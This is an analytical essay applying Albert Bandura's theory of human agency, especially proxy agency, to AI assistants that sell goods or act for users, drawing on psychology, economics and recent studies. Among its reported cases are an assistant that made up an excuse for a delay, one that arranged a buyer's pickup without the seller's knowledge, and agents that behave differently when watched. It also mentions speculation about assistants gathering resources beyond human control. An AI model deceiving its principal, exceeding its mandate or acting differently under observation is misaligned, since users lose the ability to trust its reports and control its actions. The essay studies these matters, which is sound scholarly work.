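# Proxy and distributed agency: how theories of human agency apply when AI assistants act for a person

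## Bandura's theory of human agency

In psychology, agency is the capacity to make things happen intentionally through one's actions. Someone selling a bicycle exercises agency when she sets a price, writes an advertisement, answers replies and hands the bicycle to a buyer. She can also ask an AI assistant, a system that advises a user or carries out tasks for them, to sell it for her. The assistant then writes the advertisement and haggles, and she may do nothing between the request and the handover. The sale still happens because she wanted it, but she performed hardly any of the actions that led to it, so it is no longer obvious who is acting.

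Albert Bandura (1925–2021), a Canadian-born psychologist at Stanford University, developed a social cognitive theory that could cover AI assistants acting for a person. It holds that people shape their lives by acting themselves, by getting others to act for them, and by acting together. Bandura had human helpers in mind, writing that children turn to their parents and citizens to their elected representatives.

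AI systems have only recently become able to run such errands. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company each told one of its Claude models, in an interview of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. The models then listed the goods, haggled in ordinary language and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without going back to the employees for approval. In parallel runs of the market, with the same seller and buyer, a stronger model sold a folding bicycle in need of repair for $65 and a weaker one sold it for $38. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a similar sale by Muse, Meta's publicly available assistant. Within days of its launch in September 2026, Muse had agreed a price with a buyer on Facebook Marketplace and arranged the pickup, but the seller did not know that anyone was coming.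 People use AI companions, by contrast, mainly for conversation, friendship or emotional support. These companions talk at any hour and for as long as the user likes, and many retain details from earlier conversations.

### The four functions of agency

Bandura defined an agent as someone who intentionally produces certain effects by their actions. In his 2001 article in the *Annual Review of Psychology*, he divided this capacity into four functions, and he thought all of them worked through consciousness.

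Bandura began with intentionality. An intention is a commitment to bring something about, not just a prediction. A man who thinks he will probably be late tomorrow is predicting his own behaviour, but if he resolves to leave the house at eight, he has made a commitment that he can keep or break. Intentions come with plans, which are nearly always incomplete because nobody can foresee every detail, so people fill in the rest as they go. Bandura also separated intentions from their results, using an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Hamlet stabs the man behind the tapestry, believing him to be the king, and kills Polonius. He means to stab the man but not to kill Polonius. He is still an agent, because agency in this theory consists in originating an action for a purpose, whether or not the action turns out well.

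Forethought extends agency in time. People set goals, imagine the likely outcomes of their actions, and let these imagined outcomes guide what they do now. A student who pictures herself failing next month's examination opens the textbook tonight. In Bandura's account, it is her present picture of the failure that moves her to study, since a future event does not exist yet and cannot cause anything in the present.

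Agents also need self-reactiveness to carry out their plans and pursue their goals. Bandura (1991) analysed this kind of self-regulation as a sequence of monitoring, judgement and reaction, in which people watch what they are doing, compare it with a standard and respond to the comparison. A runner preparing for a marathon notes her times, compares them with the pace she needs, and feels pleased or annoyed; the annoyance motivates her to train the next morning. People regulate their moral conduct in the same way, with two differences. Their standards of performance rise as their skill improves, but they do not revise their moral standards from week to week. They also react much more strongly to breaking a moral standard than to a poor running time. They can switch this moral reaction off, which Bandura called moral disengagement.

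Self-reflectiveness is the capacity to examine one's own thoughts, values and abilities. Bandura thought it the most distinctly human of the four properties of agency. A doctor who has missed a diagnosis may ask whether she lacked the knowledge or was in a hurry, and then whether she belongs in that branch of medicine. People also reflect on their values when two of them conflict and they have to favour one.

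Bandura kept the same list when he restated the theory in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (2007) and in *Agency*, a short statement on his website. But in a retrospective article near the end of his life, Bandura (2018) listed only three properties: forethought, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness. He moved the making of action plans from intentionality to forethought. He did not explain the change, and little else in the theory seems to depend on it. The older list has the advantage of separating the commitment to act from the ability to imagine the result, since a person can imagine a hallway without the old bicycle for years and never resolve to sell it.

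### Self-efficacy

Bandura gave more weight to self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can produce the results they want in a given domain, than to any other judgement people reach by reflecting on themselves. He held that every other motive rests on it. People who doubt that their actions will work have little reason to begin, and less reason to carry on when things become difficult. The belief also influences which goals they set, how they interpret setbacks and which options they consider. For example, a school-leaver who is certain that she cannot do mathematics never looks at engineering courses, so she never learns whether she was right.

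Self-efficacy is different from an expectation about outcomes, though people often confuse the two. A candidate may be sure that she can give an excellent interview and still expect the owner to hire a relative. Self-efficacy is also compatible with selflessness and with working with others, though people often assume otherwise. Bandura gave the example of Gandhi, whose confidence in his own power to act served a cause for which he sacrificed a great deal.

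Self-efficacy is specific to a domain. A surgeon may be confident about operating but not about filing a tax return, and a single score for her general confidence would hide this difference. Bandura criticized published studies that used faulty measures, and he wrote a guide to building scales that each cover a single area of activity, with items graded by difficulty.

His work on phobias had led him to study this belief closely. In a treatment called guided mastery, the therapist helps patients do what they fear in manageable steps. Bandura reported that patients lost their phobias and, at follow-up, were also taking on other activities they had long avoided. These results are a little hard to square with the claim that self-efficacy is tied to particular domains, since overcoming a phobia apparently changed what patients thought they could do elsewhere. Bandura responded by treating this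 spread as something to measure. Scales that cover several domains show how far a person's confidence in one extends to the others.

### Triadic codetermination

Bandura claimed that personal factors, behaviour and environment influence one another. He called this triadic codetermination and, on the *Social Cognitive Theory* page of his website, triadic reciprocal causation. Personal factors include beliefs, goals and feelings, and the environment includes other people and physical surroundings. Bandura therefore took neither side in psychologists' long dispute over whether the causes of behaviour lie in the person or in the situation.

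A man who believes he is bad at bargaining gives way at the first objection. Buyers notice and push harder, so he gets a poor price, which confirms his belief. His belief shapes his behaviour, his behaviour shapes how buyers treat him, and their treatment reinforces his belief. A change at any point could break the circle. For example, a friend might coach him, or he might start selling in a shop where nobody haggles.

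Bandura concluded from this that people have some freedom to shape their lives, because personal factors are among the causes, but not full control. Chance also plays a part. He liked to tell of an academic publisher who took an empty chair near the entrance of a lecture hall as it was filling up, and some months later married the woman in the next seat. In his 2006 article, *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, he applied the idea of two-way influence to whole societies. People create social systems, which then organise and influence people's lives.

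Because Bandura's model lets personal factors, behavior and environment each affect the other two, it can fit almost any result, and it does not by itself predict which influence will be strongest in a given case. It is better understood as a guide to what to study. A researcher who follows it will measure people's beliefs as well as their behavior, and will expect both to change their surroundings.

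### Individual, proxy and collective agency

According to Bandura, most earlier research on agency had dealt almost entirely with people acting on their own. He extended the theory to two other modes.

Individual agency means bringing about an outcome by one's own action. It is limited to what a person can directly control, which excludes many of the conditions that affect daily life. Proxy agency means securing an outcome by getting someone or something else to act on one's behalf, though Bandura himself wrote of getting other people to act. Collective agency means securing an outcome by acting together on a shared belief that the group can succeed.

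The owner could sell the same bicycle in any of the three ways without a computer. She might sell it herself, or ask her brother, who knows about bicycles, to sell it for her. Or she and her neighbours might organise a street sale, because none of them could draw a crowd alone but they believe they can together.

The person served exercises proxy agency by influencing the helper. A client who persuades a lawyer to take her case is acting as an agent, even though the lawyer does all the arguing in court. The lawyer has her own intentions and standards, and she exercises her own agency when she argues the case. Because proxy agency requires influencing the helper, a person who only benefits from someone else's action does not exercise it. If an uncle pays off his nephew's debts without any prompting from the nephew, the nephew is better off but has not exercised proxy agency.

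In collective agency, participants pool their efforts toward a common purpose, whereas a proxy may work only for the fee. Bandura grew up among people who lived by pooling their efforts. His parents came to Canada from Eastern Europe in 1900, and the homesteaders of rural Alberta had to clear wooded land by hand and build their own roads, schools and churches with very little outside help. In his theory, the members' shared belief in what they can do together sustains such an effort, though Bandura denied that this gives a group a mind of its own.

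### Why people use proxies, and what it costs them

The 2001 article gives the fullest account of why people hand matters over to others. Sometimes they have no direct control. A tenant cannot change housing law, so she writes to her representative. In other cases they could have direct control but have never learned the necessary skill, like a traveller who hires an interpreter. People also use proxies for things they can do well themselves, because they believe someone else will do them better, or because they don't want the burden.

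Bandura argued that people often give up control of matters they could manage themselves, and he rejected the common view among psychologists that a desire for control is a basic human drive. People give up control because it takes long hours to learn a skill and more to keep it current as conditions change, and because control brings responsibility, strain and risk. Even small tasks can be a burden. The technology journalist Kinchlow (2026), who has sold everything from cars to Pokémon cards on Facebook Marketplace, wrote in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* that creating the listing is usually the easy part, but buyers' questions about availability and requests for a lower price can turn a simple sale into "a part-time job".

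Bandura observed that people can use proxies in ways that help them develop, as when handing over one task frees time to become good at another, or in ways that keep them from building their own abilities. The second use leaves them with what he called a "vulnerable security", which rests on the competence, power and favours of others. Each of these can fail separately. An accountant may be incompetent. A representative may be able and willing but lose the vote. A brother who has always repaired the car may fall out with the family, leaving the car's owner unable to repair it because she never learned how. The dependence is hard to notice partly because the security is real while it lasts.

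Bandura supported his account of proxy agency more with everyday cases than with experiments. Looking back over his career, he described programmes of research on goals, self-regulation, self-efficacy and learning by observation, but he gave proxy agency a few sentences and mentioned no comparable programme on it. His account of why people delegate is plausible, and parts of it are close to common sense, but it has had much less direct testing than his account of self-efficacy.

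Bandura insisted that relying on proxies is not a failure of independence, because nobody has the time or energy to master every area of life. Each person must leave some things to others in order to manage the rest. The balance between individual, proxy and collective agency may vary between cultures, and people within one culture act communally in some matters and individually in others. But Bandura wrote that people everywhere need all three modes "to make it through the day". For example, a woman exercises individual agency when she drives herself to work, proxy agency when she leaves her pension to a fund manager, and collective agency when she joins a residents' meeting about the local bus route. She probably would not want to manage the pension herself.

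## Whether an AI assistant can be a proxy

Bandura's examples of proxies, such as parents and elected representatives, are all people who can act for themselves. The brother who sells the bicycle knows what he is doing and why, and he could have said no. Bandura's 2018 retrospective, also called *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, describes proxies more loosely, as others who have the "resources, knowledge, and means" to act for someone. An assistant that can log in to the owner's marketplace account has the means, and it may well know more about the price of used bicycles than her brother does. It is less clear whether Bandura's "others" include an assistant. That depends on whether an assistant is an agent in his sense and whether a proxy has to be one.

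### The four functions in an AI assistant

Some definitions of an agent are easy to meet. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI* (University of Michigan working paper, updated July 2026), don't pick one definition but list seven capacities that a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. It can represent its surroundings, pursue goals, form expectations, choose between actions, plan and monitor itself, learn from feedback, and do all this without outside control. A sponge larva that swims toward light and settles on a reef has a little of this, as does a robotic vacuum cleaner. Current assistants have much more. Bandura's four functions overlap with the list but require more, because he tied each of them to a person's conscious life.

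Assistants already do the planning that goes with intentionality. Chai and Railton describe a user who asks for a film ticket for a given evening. The agent looks up showings and reviews, allows for what the user has liked before, and buys the ticket, filling in the plan as it goes, as a person would. But an intention in Bandura's theory is also a commitment. Chai and Railton note that humans still set most of the end goals and leave the system only the sub-goals and plans. That cannot be the whole difference between an assistant and a person, since the brother got his goal from his sister, and a lawyer gets hers from a client. The brother also agreed to help when he could have done other things that weekend, and he will owe his sister an explanation if he forgets. It is hard to find anything in an assistant that corresponds to agreeing, although it can have the persistence that a commitment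 gives to human action, and may pursue the sale more persistently than he would through a week of bad offers. Assistants do refuse some requests, which looks a little like withholding agreement, but developers train them to do so.

The match is closer for forethought. An assistant that estimates how quickly the bicycle would sell at $60 and at $80, and then lists it at $70, acts on a present picture of the future, much as people do. But it seems to lack the motive. The student opens her textbook because she minds failing, whereas the assistant's forecast only ranks the options. Bandura also wrote in his retrospective that long-range forethought gives a person's life direction, coherence and meaning. As far as anyone can tell, an assistant has no life for its forecasts to direct.

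Bandura broke self-reactiveness into monitoring, judgement and reaction. An assistant monitors and judges its work when it rereads its advertisement and notices that it left out the broken gears, and it can then correct the text. But Bandura used "reaction" to mean self-sanctions, in which people think well of themselves when they keep to their moral standards and feel self-contempt when they break them. Chai and Railton argue that AI agents can meet with setbacks and gains in pursuing their goals, and that these work as punishment and reward when the systems learn. But engineers usually decide what counts as a reward in training, which makes it more like a sanction from outside. Chai and Railton also write that chatbots have no unified self, consciousness or affect, and only simulate traits such as supportiveness. On their view, an assistant that apologises for leaving out the gears has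 only produced the words of a reaction. The lack of self-sanctions is probably the most important gap in practice, because Bandura thought that they keep people's conduct in line with their standards. If an assistant never lies to a buyer, that must be because of its training and instructions.

Researchers have tried to measure self-reflectiveness in language models, the systems on which current assistants run. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) describes a self-efficacy questionnaire of six statements about what a model can do. The model rates its confidence in each from 0 to 100, then rates a version with "cannot" in place of "can" to check consistency. *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations* (2025) also uses Bandura's term, but for something that encouraging words can raise in a model. A person's self-efficacy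 affects what she does, whereas a model's confidence rating is primarily an answer to a question and may have little to do with what the model does next. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a mismatch of this kind.

People misjudge themselves too, and Chai and Railton point out that people can't fully see into their own minds, so inaccurate self-assessment alone would not disqualify an assistant. But the doctor who missed a diagnosis asks whether she belongs in that branch of medicine because the answer could change how she lives. An assistant can check whether its diagnosis was right, but it has no career to reconsider as a result.

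### Bandura's automatons

Bandura asked so much of agents because he thought agency depends on consciousness. In his 2001 article he wrote that people without phenomenal and functional consciousness would be automatons, acting without subjectivity or conscious control and having no life that meant anything to them. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as pain or the taste of coffee. By functional consciousness he meant the deliberate use of information to choose, regulate and evaluate one's actions.

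Assistants do something like the functional part. Chai and Railton see the possible beginnings of a related capacity, access consciousness, in AI systems that build models of themselves. Access consciousness is the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide action. They see little reason at present to think that AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, but add that researchers understand very little about it, including what it contributes to thinking.

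If they are right, an assistant is a very capable automaton by Bandura's standard. This conclusion depends on the judgement about phenomenal consciousness, for which there is no agreed test. Bandura was explaining what makes people agents, and he did not say that a helper must be conscious for someone to act through it. An assistant could therefore fail all four tests and still be a proxy.

### The assistant as a tool

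A strict reader of Bandura could argue that a proxy must be an agent and that an assistant is therefore a tool. Someone using an assistant would then be exercising individual agency, as she would with a spreadsheet. *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025) comes close to this view. It applies Bandura's theory to people writing in a non-native language and treats AI-generated sentences as a resource for the writer. It recommends designs that let people monitor, evaluate and influence these sentences over designs in which the AI acts on their behalf. It also cites earlier research in which people reported a greater loss of agency when AI drafted a whole email than when it made specific suggestions at their request. Someone who reads ten suggestions and keeps four is still writing her own email, so "individual agency" fits her case.

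Individual agency does not describe the bicycle sale well, because an owner who says "sell it" does not directly control the haggling. The seller who used Muse did not know that it had arranged for a buyer to come to the house, which a tool such as a drill could not do.

Chai and Railton observe that driverless taxis would be no use to the public if riders had to specify every action, so the vehicle has to make many choices for itself. A passenger who names a street to a human driver is exercising proxy agency in Bandura's sense. If the taxi is driverless, the tool view implies that she is acting individually, even though she gives the same instruction, has just as little control, and will be just as late if the taxi takes a wrong turn. A defender of the tool view could reply that a human driver has a conscience and might refuse to jump a red light. That difference affects how far she should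 trust the driver, but the passenger is doing the same thing in either taxi.

### The assistant as a competent stand-in

Perhaps, then, a proxy needs only to be able to do the job and respond to what the principal, the person it serves, wants. Some writers on AI take roughly this position. *Distributed agency in second language learning and teaching through generative AI* (2024) states that AI's ability to act autonomously for people "does not presuppose consciousness". *Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* (2026) bases its account of delegation on what it calls delegation fidelity, and holds that this explains more than trust or transparency alone. *Agentivism* (2026), a theory of learning with AI, also allows a generative system to be the proxy, but places it outside the norms of authorship and responsibility.

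Chai and Railton offer the best argument for this view, although they are discussing how to regulate AI, not Bandura. The law already deals with artificial agents, namely companies and public institutions. A company can outlive all its members, own property that belongs to none of them and pursue its own goals. Courts can fine it or break it up without supposing that it has a unified psyche or moral feelings. People already rely on such bodies to act for them, for example when an investment firm manages their pension. So a proxy does not need a single mind. But a company acts largely through employees who can be ashamed of what they do for it, so the comparison does not show that a proxy can do without minds altogether.

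Competence and responsiveness are also too easy to satisfy. A thermostat keeps a house at the temperature its owner sets, but hardly anyone would say that it represents her as a lawyer does. A proxy also seems to need some discretion over the means. A simple thermostat has only one response to cold, whereas an assistant told to sell a bicycle chooses the wording, the opening price and which buyer to answer first. Discretion comes in degrees, as does the control that people give up to their helpers, so borderline cases, such as an email filter that decides what counts as junk, are not much of an objection.

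Responsiveness can also fail. Chai and Railton remark that a capable assistant "could become a proxy", but ask whether it would stay in that role. They imagine assistants that build up resources, offer services to others and operate without any human control. This is speculation, but the same point applies to human helpers. An accountant who starts moving a client's money into his own account is no longer acting as the client's proxy, however competent he is.

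### Agency as something people attribute

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Greta Timaite and Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick argue that it is a mistake to ask whether a system has agency. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual. When people attribute agency, they also hold the agent accountable. The attribution can vary between observers. In an experiment they cite, some people who talked with a chatbot came to see it as an agent and others did not. On this view, it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing agency", as some researchers and companies do.

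Timaite and Castelle compared six influential mid-1990s definitions of an agent to show what AI research had left out. They checked whether each definition gave the agent control over its behaviour, the ability to design that behaviour for a purpose, and the ability to anticipate how others would react. They also checked for accountability through praise and blame, a right to act, or a duty to act. All six definitions included control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included anticipation or duty, and none included praise and blame or a right to act. Timaite and Castelle chose the six as typical examples, so the comparison illustrates these omissions but does not measure how common they were.

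They end with questions for people who use AI agents. Would you blame or praise the agent for what it did? Could it truly answer for its actions, given that models readily produce explanations that may have little connection to their earlier outputs? Would you give it a gift and expect one in return? They suggest that if any of these sounds absurd, AI agents have little agency, despite all the talk about them.

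Timaite and Castelle's practical worry is that the company that built and sold a model can avoid blame if the public comes to believe that the model acted. They fear that legal personhood for AI agents, which some writers have proposed, would allow "agency washing", in which companies avoid liability for what their products do, though they think such a status is unlikely in the near future. They would prefer society to license agency, with clear accountability, as California has done by granting and revoking permission for driverless cars. In a conference talk, the philosopher Hipólito (2026) similarly argued that the label "Agentic AI" obscures institutional incentives and human choices.

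Recent evidence supports part of their theory. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. In such systems, a timer may wake the model while the user is away, and the model then decides whether to send a message. The participants understood these mechanisms but still experienced the companion as making its own choices. They regarded the wake-up as their own doing and the decision to send a message as the companion's. One would expect this if people come to attribute agency to a system through their relationship with it. However, nine of the ten described their companions as romantic partners, so they may not be a good guide to how people see an assistant that sells bicycles.

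The same interviews are evidence against the claim that agency is in no way a property of the system. Participants attributed autonomy where the code left a decision to the model, and Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy in these companies is both designed and attributed. An assistant's discretion is real regardless of what people think of it. In Anthropic's market, the weaker model sold the broken bicycle for less whether or not the seller regarded it as an agent.

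Timaite and Castelle thought it would be pointless to blame a model that could not go on learning. Many assistants now have a memory that lasts between sessions, so a complaint this week may affect what one does next week, though it might not. Feng and colleagues inspected the code and instructions of twelve open-source projects, including both companions and assistants, and found that whether a limit holds depends on whether code enforces it or the model is only given a written instruction. A user who complains to such a system is adjusting its settings, perhaps unreliably, which falls well short of holding someone to account.

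Timaite and Castelle are more convincing about blame than about what agency is. Their warning also applies, in a way they do not discuss, to any use of Bandura's theory in this area. If the user exercises proxy agency, a company could say that the user did it and that the company only supplied the means. The Muse seller would then be answerable for an appointment she knew nothing about. But who exercised agency is a separate question from who should answer for the result. Chai and Railton expect that in the near term responsibility will lie with either the producer or the user, not with the system.

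### Three meanings of proxy agency

Researchers who apply Bandura's term to AI often change its meaning. For Bandura, proxy agency belongs to the principal, who exercises it by influencing the helper. But *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2023) defines it as acting on behalf of someone else, so the agency belongs to the helper.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) mix the two meanings of proxy agency in *Synergizing Human-AI Agency*, a study of library chatbots. They interviewed 11 people from public libraries across the United States about their concerns, built a tool called CoAGent that lets library staff make their own chatbots, and had another 12 people from such libraries try it. They define proxy agency as the capacity in which an AI system serves as an intermediary for a human user, within the authority the user has delegated.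 But they also gloss it as "rely on others to act", which describes the user.

The confusion affects how Zheng and colleagues sorted the interviews. They put a concern under proxy agency if it was about the AI serving human needs, handing tasks to humans or keeping within limits that humans set. These concerns included a worry that chatbots would push staff aside and questions about how many tasks a chatbot should take on. But they put one participant's wish for an easy way to check and update the chatbot's knowledge under collaborative agency, although this is the kind of influence over a helper that Bandura meant by proxy agency. They treated concerns about AI acting alone as a matter of "AI personhood". One participant with such a concern saw "an accountability gap" and wondered whether to blame the AI for its algorithm or the staff for using it.

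The study produced 23 heuristics for judging services in which people and AI share agency. It also proposed nine basic entitlements for the AI, including ownership, fair treatment and freedom of expression. Saying that a chatbot is owed fair treatment is a large step from saying that it answers questions for a librarian. The step seems smaller if one has already described answering questions as a kind of agency the chatbot has.

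*The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft from 2026, uses "proxy agency" to mean a user's feeling that the AI's actions are continuous with her own will. That feeling deserves study, but it is a poor definition of proxy agency because it can be wrong. *Sense of Agency*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that people sometimes feel they have done something they did not do, and sometimes fail to feel responsible for what they did. An owner might feel that she made a sale she never asked for, or feel no connection to one she planned in detail.

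Proxy agency here keeps Bandura's meaning, in which the person served exercises it, except that the helper may be a system if it has some discretion over the means and responds to what the principal wants. This definition lets us call an assistant a proxy without deciding whether it is conscious, and treat how the user feels about the outcome and who should answer for it as separate questions. It also keeps the focus on the user's influence. An owner who tells an assistant to sell her bicycle for at least $60 exercises proxy agency if that instruction guides what the assistant does. If the assistant ignores it and takes the first offer of $40, she has still sold her bicycle, but not on the terms she set.

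## How an instruction becomes an action

When an owner has an assistant sell her bicycle, she decides to hand over the task and says what she wants. The assistant works out the details, deals with buyers and reports back, and she then judges the result. Bandura's four functions describe a person who does all of this herself. When an assistant handles the middle steps, the owner keeps some of the functions and performs others only if she makes the effort.

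Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, matches each function to a part of the work of supervising AI agents that write software. Intentionality means framing the problem and specifying precisely what the agent should do. Forethought means anticipating how the agent might fail and setting limits before it starts. Self-reactiveness means watching the agent work and stepping in to steer it. Self-reflectiveness means evaluating both the finished code and one's own way of working with the agent, including whether one relied on it too much. Alenezi turns this into a cycle for students, who specify a task, delegate it within limits, check the result against criteria they fixed in advance, and then accept it or send it back. Before any change they cannot undo, they also check who is accountable for it.

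Alenezi proposed this mapping for training engineers but did not test it. It describes a diligent supervisor, whereas someone who asks an assistant to sell a bicycle during her lunch break may do very little supervising, and may have handed over the task to avoid that work. The mapping also gives the engineer no part in working out the means, which the agent mostly does, although Bandura counted action plans as part of intentionality.

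### Deciding to delegate

The user still decides whether to delegate, and that decision calls for self-reflectiveness and forethought. She has to judge how well she could do the task herself and what else she could do with the time. She also needs some proxy efficacy, or confidence that her helper can do what is needed. By delegating, she can lose any benefit that depends on her doing the task herself.

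*Delegating (or not) to machines*, by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues, reports four preregistered studies about managers who could let an AI assistant talk to their staff for them. The studies had 2,507 participants in the United States. In one, 206 managers said how often they would let an assistant collect feedback from their staff instead of asking for it themselves. The average was 44 per cent of the time, which the researchers took as a sign of reluctance because it was below 50 per cent. That threshold is rather arbitrary, and handing over 44 per cent of such conversations is hardly a refusal, although about one in six managers said they would never use the assistant. When managers explained why they would sometimes avoid it, 53 per cent mentioned showing care for their staff and 28 per cent mentioned keeping control.

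The other studies tested these two reasons. The researchers asked 1,199 adults to imagine managing a team of 20 and showed them an email that ChatGPT had written to an overworked employee. People who saw a warm email were willing to use the assistant 32 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent for those who saw a cool and efficient one. Telling people they could fully customise the assistant had a smaller effect, raising the figure from 24 to 29 per cent. In another study, 302 managers considered handing routine messages to either a human or an AI assistant. They would use the human 49 per cent of the time and the AI 41 per cent. They expected the AI to convey less care, but they did not expect to have significantly less control over it.

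In the last study, 599 managers believed they were leading a real online team, but the team did not exist. For each of six topics, they chose whether to ask the team for feedback themselves or have an AI assistant do it. They chose the assistant 31 per cent of the time for matters such as bullying, and 71 per cent of the time for routine matters such as deadlines. The second figure is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to delegate to AI.

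Bandura's main explanation for why people give up control is that control is a burden. These studies add that who acts is sometimes part of the outcome. A manager's assistant can find out whether someone on the team is being bullied, but it cannot make it true that the manager cared enough to ask.

### Stating the goal

When the owner tells the assistant to sell the bicycle, the commitment to sell is hers, so she still exercises intentionality. But she cannot state every detail, and this would be true even without an AI. Bandura adopted the idea that intentions begin as partial plans from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used this idea in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* to design a reasoning system for agents, human or robotic, that have limited time to think. In their example, a woman decides to pick up a book at a bookshop but leaves open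 which route to take and whether to pay by Visa or MasterCard. Settling everything in advance would often waste effort, because circumstances may change. But she has to choose the route before she sets out and the card before she pays.

When she fills in the plan herself, she forms a further intention with each detail she adds, such as paying with her MasterCard. If an assistant orders the book for her, she intends to buy the book but not to use that particular card or shop. Similarly, the bicycle's owner intends the sale but not the wording, the opening price or the choice of buyer. Hamlet chose to stab, whereas someone who delegates to an assistant may never have thought about the means.

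She can narrow this gap by saying more. Her mandate, which is what she has authorised the assistant to do through a single or standing instruction, might include a lowest price and a rule against giving out her address. But saying more helps only if she adds the right things. Alenezi cites a study of beginning students whose written requests for code had failed. Requests were more likely to succeed when they stated details such as the inputs, the outputs and the unusual cases. Replacing informal words with correct technical terms mostly did not help, and some students got stuck because they kept rewording a failed request without adding information.

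The participants in *Project Deal*, the market in which Claude models traded for Anthropic's employees, stated their goals in a short interview. One wanted to seem nice to colleagues and "not a haggler". Another told the model to start with very low offers. A third asked the model to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. Anthropic found that telling a model to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether goods sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic put the effect at about $1, which was not statistically significant.

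The price a seller named seems to have mattered more than the bargaining style she asked for, although people who named higher prices may simply have owned better things. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that prompting strategies affect how well agents perform, so it would be rash to conclude that telling an assistant how to bargain makes no difference.

### Filling in the plan

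In Bratman and colleagues' account, a person's existing plans also rule out options that conflict with them. Someone who plans to spend all her cash at lunch cannot consistently plan to pay cash for a book that afternoon, though she can still plan to buy it with a card. People can rule out such options because they know their other plans, but an assistant can take account only of the plans it knows about.

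In *Project Deal*, a model bought one participant the same snowboard he already owned. Anthropic was impressed that the model had guessed his tastes so well from so little information, but acknowledged that a person probably would not have bought a duplicate. He could have rejected the purchase in a moment if the model had been able to ask him.

Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, argues that requirements such as keeping one's plans consistent apply partly because of their connection with governing one's own life. If so, a user whose assistant books two appointments for the same hour loses some self-governance as well as the time it takes to cancel one.

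At this step the user exercises forethought mainly through the limits she set in advance, while the assistant does the detailed forecasting. Circumstances may change after she gives the instruction. Bratman and colleagues wrote that an agent that reconsiders its plans at every surprise will think too much, and one that rarely does will miss important changes. A designer has to strike a similar balance in deciding when an assistant should stop and consult the user.

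### Hidden information and hidden action

Economists study the relation between a person and a helper in principal-agent theory. In this theory, an agent is anyone who acts for the principal, and need not have Bandura's four functions. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two ways the principal can lack information.

In hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does. Arrow's example is a patient who cannot tell whether her doctor is being as diligent as possible. She cannot reliably judge the doctor's effort by the outcome, because chance also plays a part, and patients sometimes recover after careless treatment or die after excellent treatment. In Arrow's terms, the outcome is a random variable whose distribution depends on the action.

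When there is hidden information, the principal may see what the agent did but lacks some of the knowledge the agent acted on. For example, an owner can see that her assistant accepted the second offer for her bicycle, but she cannot tell whether that was wise unless she also knows how much interest there was from other buyers.

*Project Deal* includes an odd case of hidden action. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, a model made up an explanation for a delay, saying that life had been busy since it moved into a new place. The outing went ahead happily, so the outcome gave no hint of what the model had said.

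The usual remedy in economic theory is to tie the agent's pay to the result, as when a tenant farmer keeps a share of the crop. This works on people because they want the money and would otherwise rather avoid the effort, but an AI assistant that bargains poorly isn't trying to save effort. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) therefore treats an AI agent as something whose recommendations vary with what it knows about the user, without assuming that it has intentions or even a utility function. This variation can harm the user whether or not the assistant intends to exploit her, for example if it recommends more expensive goods to people it infers are rich. Ordinary incentives still apply to whoever charges for the assistant's work. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) notes that billing for an agent's computational effort creates a severe moral hazard, because the user pays for effort she cannot see.

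The theory also explains why checking everything doesn't solve the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies to AI agents the costs of delegation that the economists Jensen and Meckling described in 1976. The principal spends something on monitoring, and the agent spends something on assuring her that it will behave. The principal also bears a residual loss, because the agent's decisions still differ from those she would have made. When a user gives an AI agent wider powers, she has less to review, but more can go wrong. An owner who approves every message to buyers will have few surprises, but reviewing the messages may take her as much work as writing them.

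Classical theory is mainly about how the principal can learn what the agent knows. With an AI assistant, getting the principal's knowledge to the assistant is often at least as important. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a longer chain, in which a client instructs a wealth manager who uses an AI system. The system's information about the client depends on what the manager records and passes on. If the client mentions that she will need the money in two years and the manager forgets to write it down, the system may plan as though she had said nothing.

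A user who watches the assistant and intervenes is exercising self-reactiveness on its work, the function she most easily gives up during execution. But being present may not give her much control. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports simulated negotiations, including a bicycle sale, in which another language model played the user. When the simulated user was present, the user's agent got a better payout, but behaviour that the researchers classed as misaligned also became more common. Both effects appeared with all three models they tried as the user. People may supervise differently from models.

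### Failures that users report

A user who did not watch the assistant work has to rely largely on its own report. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases in which an agent had handled a task in a way the user did not expect, leaving out those where it simply could not do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem.

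The researchers drafted a list of failures from 120 posts and used a language model to look for kinds they had missed. A model then sorted the whole collection and identified 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. These posts described 6,623 failures in all, which the researchers divided into 23 kinds in seven groups. In a check against human readers on 95 posts, the model was rarely wrong when it reported a failure (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures the readers found (recall 0.66).

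| Group of failures | Number | Share | Most common kind |
|---|---:|---:|---|
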